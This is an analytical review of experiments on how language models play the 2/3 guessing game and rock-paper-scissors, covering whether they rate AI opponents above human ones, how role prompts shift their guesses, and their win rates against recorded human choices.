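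However, a model that usually names 0 can deviate only upwards, so every deviation raises its mean. The mean for gpt-4.1 is 5.10 against other AIs and 0.86 against AIs "like you". If it names only 0 or 22, its usual number against humans, it would have named 22 in about twelve of the 50 runs against other AIs and two of the 50 against AIs "like you", and 0 in the rest. The gap in means therefore shows that gpt-4.1 gives the equilibrium answer of 0 more reliably when the prompt includes "like you", not that it expects deeper reasoning from models like itself than from others.

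Kim likewise describes these models as converging "more consistently" under the third label. But consistency is weak evidence for a ranking. The phrase "like you" could make a model more certain that its opponents are AIs, because it repeats that information. It could also suggest that the opponents will think the same way, which a model can believe without thinking itself better than anyone. The argument about identical copies showed that a guess of 0 against one's own copies fits several beliefs about them.

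Some of the gaps are also tiny. gpt-5 averages 0.42 against other AIs and 0.01 against AIs "like you", and a single run in which it named 21 would account for the whole difference. For gpt-4.1-mini, the gap of 0.22 amounts to eleven points in total over 50 runs. But all eleven models lean the same way, which is harder to dismiss. If the models were independent, that would happen by chance, in either direction, only about once in a thousand times. So the label probably has some effect here too. Kim's per-model tests compare humans with each kind of AI but don't compare the two kinds of AI with each other, so they don't show in which models the effect is reliable.

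That leaves the nine graded models as the best place to look for self-preference, because their guesses can move in both directions. The self label lowers their median guesses by between 0.25 (claude-opus-4-1) and 5 (gpt-4-turbo and claude-opus-4), with an average of 2.7. Kim selected these nine for having the right order, so the average is somewhat inflated. Still, claude-opus-4's drop from 8.25 to 3.25 is substantial, and rerunning that model with several wordings of "like you" would be more informative than another t-test across all 28.

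### Does the pattern follow capability?

Kim's claim that differentiation between opponents emerges in more advanced models fits the results at the extremes, where gpt-3.5-turbo doesn't differentiate at all and every model in the gpt-5 and Claude 4 families does.

Neither release date nor size explains much about the models in the middle. gpt-4 is the oldest of OpenAI's models in the experiment after gpt-3.5-turbo, but its median falls from 14.9 against humans to 1 against other AIs and 0 against AIs "like you", a bigger drop than in most later models in the graded profile. claude-3-5-sonnet goes from 17 to 15 to 14 and fails the test, though the older claude-3-opus passes. The small models gpt-5-nano and gemini-2.5-flash-lite converge on 0 against AIs, while the much larger claude-opus-4-1 stays at 8.

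Who built the model seems to matter at least as much. Of the twelve models that converge on 0, eight are from OpenAI, three are from Google, and one, claude-haiku-4-5, is from Anthropic. Anthropic's six other models that pass all have the graded profile. Differences in training offer a simpler explanation than differences in how rational the models believe AIs to be. One company's models may have learned to give the equilibrium whenever a game-theory question mentions ideal or artificial players, while another's may have learned to show a few steps of reasoning and stop. If the depth of a model's guess against AIs instead reflected its beliefs, Anthropic's large models of 2025 would have to believe AIs are less rational than OpenAI's smallest model does.

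### How accurate the guesses were

A guess of 20 against humans implies an expected average of 30, well within the range of real groups, so it is a sensible guess when the prompt says only that the opponents are human. Ten of the 21 models have medians between 21 and 22. These are close to both the best guess in a cognitive hierarchy averaging 1.5 steps and the level-2 number, which appears in most discussions of the game. The guess alone can't show whether the models worked out how people play or remembered the number.

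The models that name 22 play as if people reason about one step ahead, which is roughly what experiments find. Kim attributes the gap to "strong priors about human inferiority in strategic reasoning", but a player with a really low opinion of people would expect random guesses and name about 33.

Other research suggests that models err in the opposite direction, by overestimating how rational people are. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* compared a large set of human decisions with the behaviour and predictions of a group of models, including GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, which Kim also tested. The two findings are compatible, because a model can rate people as less rational than AIs and still overrate them. In Kim's experiment, gpt-4o's guess of 22 implies a predicted average of 33 among people, which would slightly overrate Nagel's students and underrate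 most newspaper readers.

The right guess against AIs depends on what those AIs would choose, and Kim's table shows this for the models tested. Kim reports a mean guess of 5.39 against other AIs for the 21 models that pass, which puts the target near 3.6. (Averaging the means in the per-model table gives 4.9 and a target of 3.3.) The twelve models that guess 0 would therefore all be too low.

Suppose the 21 models played a tournament in which each named its median guess against other AIs. The average would be 4.0 and the target 2.7. gpt-4 would win with a guess of 1, claude-3-7-sonnet would come second with 5, and the models that guessed 0, including gpt-5, o3 and gemini-2.5-pro, would tie for third. If all 28 models played, gpt-3.5-turbo's 50 and claude-3-haiku's 33 would help raise the average to 7.8 and the target to 5.2, and claude-3-7-sonnet would win. Guessing 0 is a good choice when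 only the twelve models that guess 0 are playing, but it loses once enough models with higher guesses join. The models that guess 0 make the same kind of mistake as the *Spektrum* readers who submitted 0.

As a group, however, the models change their guesses by a reasonable amount. The best guess is 20 against people whose guesses average 30 and 5.2 against this field of 28 models, a drop of about 15 points. The models lowered their guesses by an average of 12.4 points.

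The AIs in the tournament guess low because their prompt tells them that they face AIs. If the same 28 models believed they were playing people, their medians would average 20.2 and the best reply to them would be 13.5. A model told only that its opponents are AIs has no information about what those AIs were told. Like the graduate students in Agranov and colleagues' study, who knew that they were playing one another, the models name low numbers partly because they expect others to do the same. That expectation can sustain itself even if people and AIs reason equally well, so the low guesses don't prove that the AIs are more rational than people.

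Accuracy against AIs "like you" is hard to define, since exact copies all win equally often whatever number they name. One rough measure is to compare a model's median guess with two thirds of the average across its own runs. Under the "like you" label, claude-opus-4's guesses averaged 4.78, giving a target of 3.2. Its median guess was 3.25, so a typical run would have landed almost exactly on the target. gpt-4o, with a median of 11 and a target of 7.7, would have missed by more than three points.

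### Newer models

The newest models in Kim's experiment, including gpt-5, claude-sonnet-4-5 and claude-haiku-4-5, came out in 2025, and their developers have since replaced them. Nobody seems to have published a replication with models released in 2026. Researchers still use the game, but for other purposes.

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) gives each model a single prompt that describes it as one of 18 players in a 2/3 game but doesn't identify the other 17. A similar prompt could supply the baseline that Kim's design lacks. Without a fourth, unlabelled prompt, we can't tell whether "humans" raises a model's guess, "AI models" lowers it, or both. If gpt-5 also guessed 22 without a label, the "humans" label would have had no effect on its guess.

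*BehaviorBench* (2026) has models play against records of human choices from MobLab, a platform for running economic experiments. These records supply real numbers to score a model's guess against, which Kim's experiment lacked because its opponents were imaginary. Combining the records with his three labels would show whether a model wins more often by changing its guess for different opponents.

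## Experiments that describe different groups of human opponents

Kim described the people in his prompts only as "humans", although real groups have averaged anywhere from 19 to 37 in this game. Alekseenko and colleagues took 16 contests from five published laboratory studies and had a language model take the place of one player. Each prompt gave the group's size, the value of p and a description of the other players, such as first-year economics students or people experiencing anger. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, all released in 2024 or 2025 and since replaced by newer models. Each model answered each prompt 50 times in separate conversations, for 4,000 answers in total. The other players were imaginary, as in Kim's experiment, and the prompts mentioned no prize.

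All five models followed the rules well enough to raise their guesses, as people do, when the target was half of the highest number instead of half of the average. The researchers used GPT-4o to classify the models' explanations, and it found steps of reasoning or an appeal to the equilibrium in all but 23. The models differed in how many steps they took, with Llama reasoning all the way to 0 in 487 of its 800 answers and Claude in only 16.

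### Guesses against students and conference audiences

For four of the contests with 18 players, the paper reports the average number that real people chose. With that average, the formula for the best guess gives the number a model should have named against them.

| Opponents | People's average | Best guess | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
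| Nagel's students, p = 1/2 | 27.1 | 13.1 | 12.7 | 20.4 | 19.6 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| Nagel's students, p = 2/3 | 36.7 | 24.0 | 16.2 | 22.0 | 22.2 | 14.9 | 2.8 |
| First-year economics students, p = 2/3 | 29.3 | 19.2 | 20.6 | 26.1 | 23.7 | 23.3 | 15.9 |
| Conference audiences, p = 2/3 | 19.0 | 12.4 | 15.3 | 20.5 | 21.6 | 7.4 | 0.7 |

Against Nagel's students at p = 2/3, the five models' average guesses range from 2.8 to 22.2, while the students themselves averaged 36.7. Alekseenko and colleagues conclude from results like this that models see their competitors as more sophisticated than human players do. A fairer comparison is with the best guess, 24.0, which is well below the students' average because the target is two thirds of the average. All five models still guess below 24.0 on average, though the two GPT models do so by only 2 points, so the models do seem to overrate the students here.

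The other rows don't show this pattern. Four of the five models underrate the first-year economics students by guessing too high. Across the table, 11 of the 20 guesses are too low and nine are too high. Llama made four of the low guesses. It averages below 7 in 11 of the 16 contests, so it seems to overrate nearly everyone.

The researchers also checked whether guesses move in the right direction. They made six comparisons, five of them between kinds of opponent, and every model passed all six. The models did less well on the size of the change. From the economics students to the conference audiences, the best guess falls by 6.8. Claude's guess falls by a similar amount, 5.2, as does GPT-4o's, at 5.6. GPT-4o mini's guess changes by only 2.2, while Gemini's and Llama's change by 15 or 16.

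All five models guessed higher against first-years than against Nagel's undergraduates, a comparison the paper doesn't include. The best guess against first-years is actually lower, because real first-years chose lower numbers than Nagel's group. The prompt described Nagel's group as undergraduates of various faculties, and "first-year" probably sounds less capable than that. A person who saw only the two descriptions might well have made the same mistake. The models seem to be adjusting to what a description suggests about people, which is often right but doesn't always match how those people play.

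### Clever, angry and sad opponents

Some descriptions mention the opponents' ability or mood. The cognitive reflection test (CRT) consists of short problems whose obvious answer is wrong, so a high score indicates someone who stops to think. In an experiment published in 2012, Brañas-Garza and colleagues found that high scorers choose lower numbers in the guessing game. Castagnetti, Proto and Sofianos reported in 2023 that angry people play it worse than a control group, and that sadness makes little difference. The games that described test scores used groups of 24 with p = 2/3, and those that described moods used groups of three with p = 0.7. The models' average guesses against these opponents were as follows.

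| Opponents | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High CRT score | 8.5 | 8.6 | 19.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Low CRT score | 27.9 | 30.4 | 23.9 | 24.9 | 23.1 |
| Angry | 25.4 | 31.9 | 35.6 | 5.3 | 10.1 |
| Sad | 15.3 | 30.3 | 22.5 | 13.7 | 2.4 |
| Neither angry nor sad | 9.8 | 23.4 | 29.8 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

Four of the models guess about 19 to 25 points lower against people who scored high on a short test than against people who scored low. Among the models that passed Kim's test, the average gap between guesses against "humans" and "other AI models" was smaller, at 15.6 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash averages 0.4 against the high scorers, close to the 0 it typically names against AIs in Kim's experiment.

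A guess of 0.4 is almost certainly far too low against real people, because it makes sense only if the other 23 players average less than 1. Even the conference audiences averaged 19. The paper compares only the direction of the models' results with that of the human CRT experiment, so it doesn't show how far off the other guesses are.

All five models guess higher against angry people than against the neutral group, in line with the human results. Four of them also guess higher against sad people, although sadness barely affected the human players. For GPT-4o, sadness adds 7.0 points and anger 8.6. When the opponents are described as feeling "neither anger nor sadness", Gemini and Llama guess almost nothing but zeros, as if people without strong feelings were perfectly rational. If the two opponents averaged 30, however, the best guess would be 18.3.

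Alekseenko and colleagues repeated the experiments with two other versions of the prompt. One replaced words with synonyms, and the other turned the game into a television show in which contestants put stones into a pot, so that the models would be less likely to recognise it. Most effects kept their direction, but many changed in size. With synonyms, GPT-4o mini's guess against Nagel's students rose from 22.2 to 33.5, a much larger change than the 4.5-point gap between its guesses against low and high scorers. In that version, it also guessed slightly higher against high scorers than against low ones. In the television version, GPT-4o's guess against the conference audiences fell from 20.5 to 7.6. The best guess is 12.4, so GPT-4o appears to underrate these audiences with the original prompt and overrate them in the television version.

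### A prompt that also tells the model who it is

The main prompt describes the player as well as the opponents. It names the group, then tells the model that it is a member too and adds, "you possess the same skills, knowledge, level of intelligence, education, etc." So when Claude guesses 27.9 against people with low test scores, it may expect them to play badly, or it may be playing the part of somebody with a low score, and either would raise the guess.

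The researchers included the clause to simulate a participant in the original experiments, since a real member of a conference audience knew that she was one of them. The prompt is sensible for that purpose, but it is a poor way to find out how a model's play depends on its opponents, because the player and the opponents change together. Agranov and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiment with people, because their players were undergraduates whichever opponents they faced.

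The two explanations also require different comparisons. If the models are replying to the opponents, we should compare their guesses with the best guess, and they err in both directions. If they are impersonating the opponents, we should compare their guesses with the people's actual choices. In the table of students and conference audiences, 18 of the 20 guesses are below the people's average. On this second reading, the models imitate people poorly by making them too clever, and the guesses are little evidence of what the models expect other players to do.

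An extra check in the paper gives some evidence that role-play matters. Alekseenko and colleagues rewrote the CRT and mood prompts to give the model the trait explicitly, with sentences such as "You are also experiencing anger." They report that the guesses stayed broadly stable. But for low CRT scores, all five models raised their guesses at both values of p, by an average of just under 5 points. The opponents were the same as before, so the description of the player is the likeliest cause. (The added words also repeat the trait, which could make the model take the opponents' low scores more seriously.)

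The one full explanation that the paper prints suggests the opposite. GPT-4o mini, facing a first-year student, writes that such students "may choose numbers based on intuition or randomness", starts from 50, and reasons its way down to 22. It is reasoning about students rather than as a student. However, this is a single answer from a small model. The data are public, and if they include the full explanations, it would be fairly easy to count how often each model speaks as a member of the group.

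Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis (2025) come closer to testing the role alone in *Approximating Human Strategic Reasoning with LLM-Enhanced Recursive Reasoners Leveraging Multi-agent Hypergames*. In a hypergame, each player has their own picture of the game, including how the other player sees it. Their program has a model read the rules, predict the opponent's number, count the layers of belief in its own reasoning, and then choose. They used the two-player game from Grosskopf and Nagel's experiment and disguised its wording to make recall from training data less likely. In one set of runs, they gave the player the profile of either a first-year student with no knowledge of game theory or a professor with expert knowledge.

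The professor's profile lowered GPT-4o's average guess from 14.0 to 10.5 and Claude 3.5 Haiku's from 28.9 to 25.2, so a role can apparently shift a guess by 3 or 4 points without any new description of the opponent. In Alekseenko and colleagues' version of the two-player game, where the player's group and the opponent's group changed together, GPT-4o's guess fell from 26.0 against students to 16.5 against a conference audience. The two experiments aren't really comparable, since the prompts differ and Trencsenyi and colleagues ran only 15 games per profile. If they were, the role would account for a bit more than a third of GPT-4o's drop in the two-group experiment.

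The profiles did not make the models play like the people they described. GPT-4o, told to play as a student, chose 14.0, while real students averaged 35.6. Without any profile it chose 11.2, and telling it to be an expert hardly changed its play.

### Model size and depth of reasoning

Role-play doesn't explain why some models respond to the descriptions and others don't. The main study's most useful evidence on this question comes from runs with older Llama models of different sizes, measured by the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training).

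| Llama model | Low CRT score | High CRT score | Economics students | Conference audiences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 47.4 | 49.5 | 49.8 | 63.6 |
| 3 billion | 35.8 | 39.4 | 43.3 | 44.5 |
| 8 billion | 43.3 | 44.0 | 43.4 | 55.9 |
| 70 billion | 35.0 | 30.3 | 35.5 | 33.1 |
| 405 billion | 32.1 | 9.7 | 29.4 | 11.6 |

The three smallest models guess higher against the more capable group in both pairs, when they should guess lower. The 70-billion-parameter model guesses slightly lower, and only the largest model guesses much lower. This resembles Fehr and Huck's finding that people below a threshold of cognitive ability don't respond to their beliefs about the other players.

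Alekseenko and colleagues emphasise that larger models come closer to the equilibrium of 0, and suggest that size may be a reliable proxy for sophistication. But adjusting to the opponents matters more for winning, because a guess nearer to 0 isn't always better. Against Nagel's students, for example, the best guess is 24.0, so the largest Llama's guess of 17.7 is too low and the 70-billion-parameter model's guess of 34.1 is too high.

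Against Nagel's students, for example, the best guess is 24.0. The largest Llama guesses 17.7, and the 70-billion-parameter model guesses 34.1.

Kader and Lee collected 100 answers from each of six models under several sets of rules and used them to estimate depth of reasoning as τ, the average number of reasoning steps in the cognitive hierarchy. Three were reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The estimates of τ for people come from earlier experiments.

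| Player | 11 players, p = 2/3 | Two players, p = 2/3 | 11 players, p = 4/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4 | 2.39 | 0.87 | 0.00 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.87 | 1.17 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 2.46 | 1.86 | 0.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking (reasoning) | 4.00 | 2.33 | 0.00 |
| o1-preview (reasoning) | 4.42 | 7.09 | 0.95 |
| People | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.36 |

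In the right-hand column, p is 4/3, so the target lies above the average, the equilibrium is 100, and a player has to reason upwards. Five of the six models look no different from random players here. Before the experiment, all six had correctly named a winning number when told what the opponents had chosen, so the five could do the arithmetic but didn't start the chain of reasoning themselves. Kader and Lee suspect that the models learned from texts in which the numbers nearly always go down. If so, some of the apparent depth of reasoning in the other columns comes from familiarity with the usual game.

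The estimated τ of 0 for Nagel's students would mean that they all guessed at random, which is hard to reconcile with the peaks in her data near 33 and 22. The estimate's margin of error reaches up to 1.09, and Claude Sonnet 4's runs from 0 to 4.23. The reasoning models probably take more steps than the students, but the difference is less precisely known than it appears in the table.

Taking more steps of reasoning doesn't always help a player win. In a population with a τ of 4.42, a player who takes four steps names about 16, which is too low against people whose guesses average 30. Kader and Lee also instruct each model to "act as a human decision maker" and describe its opponents as human. A model that reasons much further than people do may be overrating its opponents or may just be bad at acting human.

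### The two-player game, where the opponent should not matter

With two players, 0 is the dominant choice, meaning that it is at least as good as any other guess whatever the opponent does. A model that understands the game should therefore ignore the description of its opponent. All five models that Alekseenko and colleagues tested instead guessed lower against a conference audience than against students, by between 4 and 18 points. GPT-4o checked the 500 explanations from the two-player games for the dominance argument and found it in none.

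Llama's answers against the conference audience were close to 0. They averaged 0.88 with a standard deviation of 4.35, which is what 48 answers of 0 and two of 22 would produce. But Llama averaged 18.7 against students, so it seems to have chosen 0 because it expected a rational opponent to do the same. That is the wrong reason for a good answer, and it no longer applies when the opponent changes.

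None of the models in the hypergame experiment chose 0 either, with or without a profile, while about one in ten students and more than a third of the professionals in the human experiment did. *The Influence of Human-inspired Agentic Sophistication in LLM-driven Strategic Reasoners* (2025) gives slightly higher shares for the same human data, 11.9 and 37.7 percent. Trencsenyi and colleagues also write that Claude 3.5 Haiku, at 29.7, approximates the professionals, whose average they give as 27.7. Alekseenko and colleagues give that average as 21.7 and round it to 22 elsewhere. If the lower figure is right, Haiku was 8 points above the professionals.

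The exception is o1-preview, whose play in Kader and Lee's two-player game was almost fully rational. It had some help from two worked examples in the instructions, both showing that the lower number wins, but the other five models saw the same examples and didn't generalise from them. So the failure is common among models from 2024 and 2025, but language models can overcome it.

### Overrating people and ranking them last

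HSE University's press release *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* describes the main study much more simply. According to the press release, models overestimate the rationality of opponents, from first-year students to experienced scientists, and often lose by playing "too smart". This appears to contradict Kim, whose models supposedly rank people last.

The release claims more than the data support. Nobody in the study played a game, so nobody lost. In groups of 18, seven of the ten guesses against first-years and conference audiences, the kinds of opponent that the release names, are above the best guess, so those models were not playing too smart. The release also describes numbers near 0 as typically winning against conference audiences, but the winning number would have been between 12 and 13.

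Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, offers some wider support for the idea that models play closer to theory than people do. He reviews 15 comparisons of models and people in strategic games and finds that models are generally fairer, more cooperative or closer to equilibrium than people, though worse at some games that require coordination. He drew many entries from abstracts and could rarely extract the size of a difference. He has only two sources for the guessing game, one by Alekseenko and colleagues and one by Barak and Costa-Gomes, which measured people's guesses rather than models'. The review therefore adds little independent evidence on this game, and closeness to equilibrium doesn't by itself show that a model overrates its opponents.

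Teo's explanation is that models retrieve textbook solutions, while people work under mental limits. This fits Llama's choices of 0 but fits the two-player game poorly, because the textbook solution there is also 0, yet most of the models choose around 20 against students.

A model can overrate people and still rate them below AIs. In Kim's experiment, the typical guess against people was 20, which in a group of 18 implies an expected average of about 31. Nagel's students averaged 36.7, so this guess overrates them by about 6 points. If the same model guesses 0 against AIs, it rates AIs higher still.

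The same guess is nearly right for the economics students, who averaged 29.3, but it underrates the conference audiences by almost 12 points. People still come last in both comparisons, though the model no longer overestimates them.

The ranking can also fail. GPT-4o's guess of 8.6 against people with high CRT scores implies that it expects an average of about 13. That is lower than the average of any human group in the earlier tables, so GPT-4o probably overrates these people. In Kim's experiment, GPT-4o averaged 12.6 against other AIs and 11.6 against AIs like itself. Under Kim's interpretation, the lower guess of 8.6 would mean that GPT-4o considers these people more rational than AI models, including models like itself. The comparison is rough because Alekseenko and colleagues' prompt also tells GPT-4o that it is as intelligent as the high scorers. A fairer test would describe people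 with high scores and "other AI models" in otherwise identical prompts, with no description of the player.

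## Games that models played against each other and against recorded human choices

Kim and Alekseenko's team used imaginary opponents, but other researchers have had models play against each other, against recorded choices of real people, and against simple programs. A guess or move can then be scored. If the game lasts several rounds, the model can also see what its opponents have done, which is better evidence than a description.

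### Early tournaments between models

In *Strategic Interactions between Large Language Models-based Agents in Beauty Contests*, Lu (2024) had several types of language-model agent play the guessing game together. The journal version, *Game-theory behaviour of large language models* (2025), places the agents' reasoning between level 0 and level 1, below that of people in earlier experiments. At p = 2/3, those levels correspond to first guesses between 50 and 33. Over repeated rounds, the agents moved towards the equilibrium much as people do.

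Convergence of this kind takes very little reasoning: Nagel's groups also moved towards 0 while their usual depth stayed at two steps.

Lu also varied the mix of agents in a group. Agents converged faster when they faced less uncertainty about one another's strategies, and mixing strategic types made every type converge faster. Simple averaging explains only part of the second result. Suppose half of a group names two thirds of the last average, and the other half goes one step further, to four ninths. The group's average then falls from 50 to 27.8, 15.4 and 8.6. Mixing speeds up the slower half, which would have reached only 14.8 in three rounds on its own, but it slows down the faster half, which would have reached 4.4. If every type in Lu's groups did converge faster, the types must have differed in more than their number of steps, or the agents must have been doing more than reacting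 to the last average.

In *Economics Arena for Large Language Models*, Guo and colleagues (2024) set up a similar competition, EconArena, with beauty contests and auctions. Lu is a co-author, so the two studies aren't fully independent. Most models chose strategies that could raise their payoffs but fell short of equilibrium play. When models could see the history of the game, GPT-4 converged on the equilibrium faster than the others, and some models won more often. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models across academic fields, adds that no model reached the equilibrium consistently and that some followed the rules better than others.

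Guo and colleagues argue that the win rate reflects how well a model reasons about other players' strategies. It certainly measures this better than convergence does. A model whose guesses fall from round to round may be tracking its rivals, or may just have learned from its training text that guesses in this game fall to 0. When the rivals' guesses are falling too, these two behaviours look the same. But against rivals who named 40 in every round, a model that tracked them would settle near 27, while one that followed the learned pattern would fall towards 0 and lose. Winning more often when given the history of earlier rounds suggests that some models were tracking their rivals, but it doesn't show that they would have named different numbers against different rivals.

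Both studies first appeared in early 2024, so their models are several generations old.

### How a model that plays 0 loses

In an invented example, five people and two models play in one group. Model A reasons to the equilibrium and guesses 0. Model B predicts that the five people will average about 30 and that model A will guess 0. The best-reply formula then gives 15.8, so model B guesses 16. The people guess 22, 25, 33, 40 and 50, and their average of 34 is in line with what students choose. The average of all seven guesses is 26.6, which puts the target at 17.7.

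| Player | Number | Distance from the target |
|---|---|---|
| Model B | 16 | 1.7 |
| Person | 22 | 4.3 |
| Person | 25 | 7.3 |
| Person | 33 | 15.3 |
| Model A | 0 | 17.7 |
| Person | 40 | 22.3 |
| Person | 50 | 32.3 |

Model B wins and Model A comes fifth. Model B underestimated the people's choices by 4 points, but it would have won with any whole number from 13 to 21, so it could have expected anything from about 25 to 40 from the people and still won.

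Model A's 0 would have lost whatever positive numbers the others had named. If L is the lowest of the other six numbers, 0 is closer to the target than L only when the target is below half of L, which requires an average below three quarters of L. But six of the seven players name at least L, so the average is at least six sevenths of L. The same argument applies to a single 0 in any group of five or more. With more than one 0, the number can win only if more than a quarter of the players name it.

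A player who is alone in guessing 0 keeps losing when the game is repeated. As the other players' guesses fall, so does the target, but someone else's guess is always closer to it until others also guess 0. Model B has an advantage because its guesses allow for other players' mistakes, and it can improve its estimate of those mistakes after each round.

### Adapting to a label and adapting to behaviour

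A player can change its guess because of what it has been told about its opponents (adapting to a label) or because of what they have done (adapting to behaviour). Kim's experiment measured only adaptation to a label, as did the experiment by Agranov and colleagues, whose undergraduates saw none of the graduate students' numbers before guessing. The later rounds of Nagel's experiment, in which players had seen the earlier results, measured adaptation to behaviour.

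In the first round, a player may have only a label, such as "humans" or "AI", to go on. The label should matter less in later rounds, because the previous round's average is much better evidence about these particular opponents. Suppose a prompt says that a model's opponents are other AIs and that they averaged 30 in the last round. The model should name about 20 if it predicts the same average again, or about 13 if it predicts a drop of a third. It has no good reason to name 0, which would give the label more weight than the evidence.

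A researcher could test this by pairing each label with each kind of history: "humans" who averaged 30, "humans" who averaged 3, and the same for "AI models". The experiments described so far instead measure adaptation to labels in some models and to behaviour in others, and a model could easily be good at one and poor at the other.

### BehaviorBench and the human records

*BehaviorBench*, a set of tests for models used in behavioural science, provides the best evidence so far on how models play against numbers chosen by people. It uses records of economic games that people played on the MobLab platform between 2015 and 2023. In the guessing-game test, a model sees the earlier rounds of a session, including the group's average in each, and picks a whole number from 0 to 100. It wins if its number beats those of the people in the next round. The win rate is the share of sessions the model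 wins, out of up to 1,000 test cases. The people's numbers are already recorded, so the people can't respond to the model, and the researchers call the test a proxy for playing against people.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 share the best win rate among the 20 models in the current version, at 17 percent. The other models include Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, and two GPT-5.6 models. The table lists some of the win rates beside results from a separate test, in which models made a first-round guess with no history. The distance in the last column is the average number of points the model's guesses would have to move to match the spread of people's guesses.

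| Model | Sessions won | First-round distance from people's guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17% | 19.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17% | 25.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15% | 20.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 14% | 18.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12% | 18.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8% | 35.5 |
| Centaur-70B | 4% | 15.7 |

With 1,000 test cases, a win rate of 17 percent has a margin of error of about 2 percentage points, so the order of the top models is uncertain. The gap between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 is much too large to be chance. GPT-5.4 is newer and ran with high reasoning effort, while GPT-4.1 has no reasoning mode, so more reasoning evidently doesn't guarantee better guesses about other people.

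BehaviorBench doesn't report how often people win or how large the groups were, so we can't tell from a 17 percent win rate whether the best models beat the typical person. Ignoring ties, the average player in a group of n wins one time in n, so 17 percent is about average in groups of six and clearly above average in groups of ten or more.

Centaur-70B was trained to reproduce human responses in psychology experiments. Its first-round guesses are the closest to people's of any model in the table, but it wins least often. People's guesses are spread from 0 to 100, so a model that always named the winning number would imitate them poorly. The distance in the last column therefore doesn't measure skill.

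### What the newest OpenAI models seem to guess without a label

GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Terra both have a distance of exactly 35.5 from people's guesses, and GPT-5.6 Sol has one of 34.7. The simplest explanation is that the first two always named 0, the third nearly always did, and the people averaged 35.5, because the distance for a model that always names 0 equals the people's average. Always naming some very high number could produce the same distance, but that seems far less likely. An average of 35.5 would be ordinary, between those of the New York undergraduates and Nagel's students, and the best first guess in a large group would then have been about 24.

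The prompt for this test refers only to a certain number of "other players", without identifying them as people or AIs, and includes an example in which 40 wins. This is close to the unlabelled baseline that Kim's design lacked. If these models do name 0 against unidentified players, then calling the players "humans" may raise a guess to about 20, while calling them "AI models" may change nothing. But Kim tested the older gpt-5, and the two prompts differ in other ways, so this needs a test that uses the same model and changes only the label.

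Seeing earlier rounds removes most of the differences between models. Another BehaviorBench test shows each model a real person's earlier rounds as if they were the model's own, along with the group averages, and has it choose the next number. With this history, GPT-5.4's distance from people's choices falls from 35.5 to 9.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6's falls from 19.5 to 8.7, so the difference between the two models' distances shrinks from 16 points to less than one.

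Some of this improvement would have happened anyway, because people's guesses usually bunch together at low numbers in later rounds, so almost any low guess will be close to them. But GPT-5.4 was not just repeating 0. If it had been, its average error on individual choices and its distance from the whole set of choices would both equal the people's average guess. Instead, the error is 11.2 and the distance is 9.4. A model seems able to start from a very unrealistic view of its opponents and still adapt to what they do.

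### Training a model to win

An earlier version of the BehaviorBench paper also describes two models that the researchers trained on a mixture of behavioural tasks, including about 85,000 examples from the guessing game with the winning numbers as answers. After training, Qwen3-4B, a small model, won 48 percent of sessions, up from 9 percent, and Llama 3.3 70B won 50 percent, up from 6 percent. If these figures are right, the earlier rounds of a session contain far more information about the next round than general-purpose models use, and even a small model can learn to use it.

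The test may overstate the improvement, however. The researchers kept the people in the training data separate from the people in the test data, but everyone in a session shares the same group averages and winning number. If the researchers didn't also keep the sessions separate, the training data may contain the answer to a test question in the record of another player from the same session. A few averages given to one decimal place would be enough to identify the session. Rerunning the test on entirely new sessions would show how much of the improvement is real.

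### Wrong predictions and wrong replies

A low win rate can result from predicting the average badly, or from predicting it well and choosing a bad number in response. The belief-desire-intention framework, which describes an agent by what it believes, wants and intends to do, is one way to separate these two errors. Natarajkumar, Ito and Hadfi apply it to the guessing game in *Belief-Desire-Intention Dynamics in Language Models via the p-Beauty Contest*, in the workshop proceedings *ToM4AI 2026*, edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues.

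The guessing game suits this purpose because a belief about the average implies a particular number. Suppose a model in a large group states that it expects an average of 30, aims to win, and intends to name 20, which fits its belief. If it then names 0, its choice doesn't fit its intention. If it instead states from the start that it will name 0 while expecting an average of 30, the error is in the step from belief to intention. If it predicts 6, intends to name 4 and does so, its reasoning is consistent and only the prediction can be wrong. All three models would lose to an ordinary group of students, but each would need a different remedy.

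The method depends on the model's statements, but a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what it does. An alternative is to infer what a player was keeping track of from a long series of moves alone.

### Rock-paper-scissors against programmed opponents

*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) compares language models with people at rock-paper-scissors. The human data came from an earlier experiment by Brockbank and Vul, in which 411 people each played a 300-round game against one of 15 simple programs, or bots. Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues gave the same task to Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.1 and the open-weight GPT OSS 120B, all from 2025. Each model played 20 games against every bot and so made 90,000 moves.

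The people knew from their instructions that the bot's strategy was fixed, but not what it was, and the models' prompts followed those instructions. To win consistently, a player had to work out the strategy from the bot's moves. Choosing at random, which is the equilibrium strategy, wins a third of the rounds against any bot.

Some of the bots followed a fixed pattern based on recent moves 90 percent of the time. Against these bots, the two Gemini models and GPT-5.1 won more often than people did and reached a near-optimal win rate sooner. People eventually reached a similar rate, so much of the models' advantage came from learning faster. These models also did better against two of the most complex patterns, where people stayed close to chance, but neither people nor models beat the most complex one. GPT OSS 120B did worse than people, and its win rate fell as the game went on, perhaps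 because it couldn't make use of a long history.

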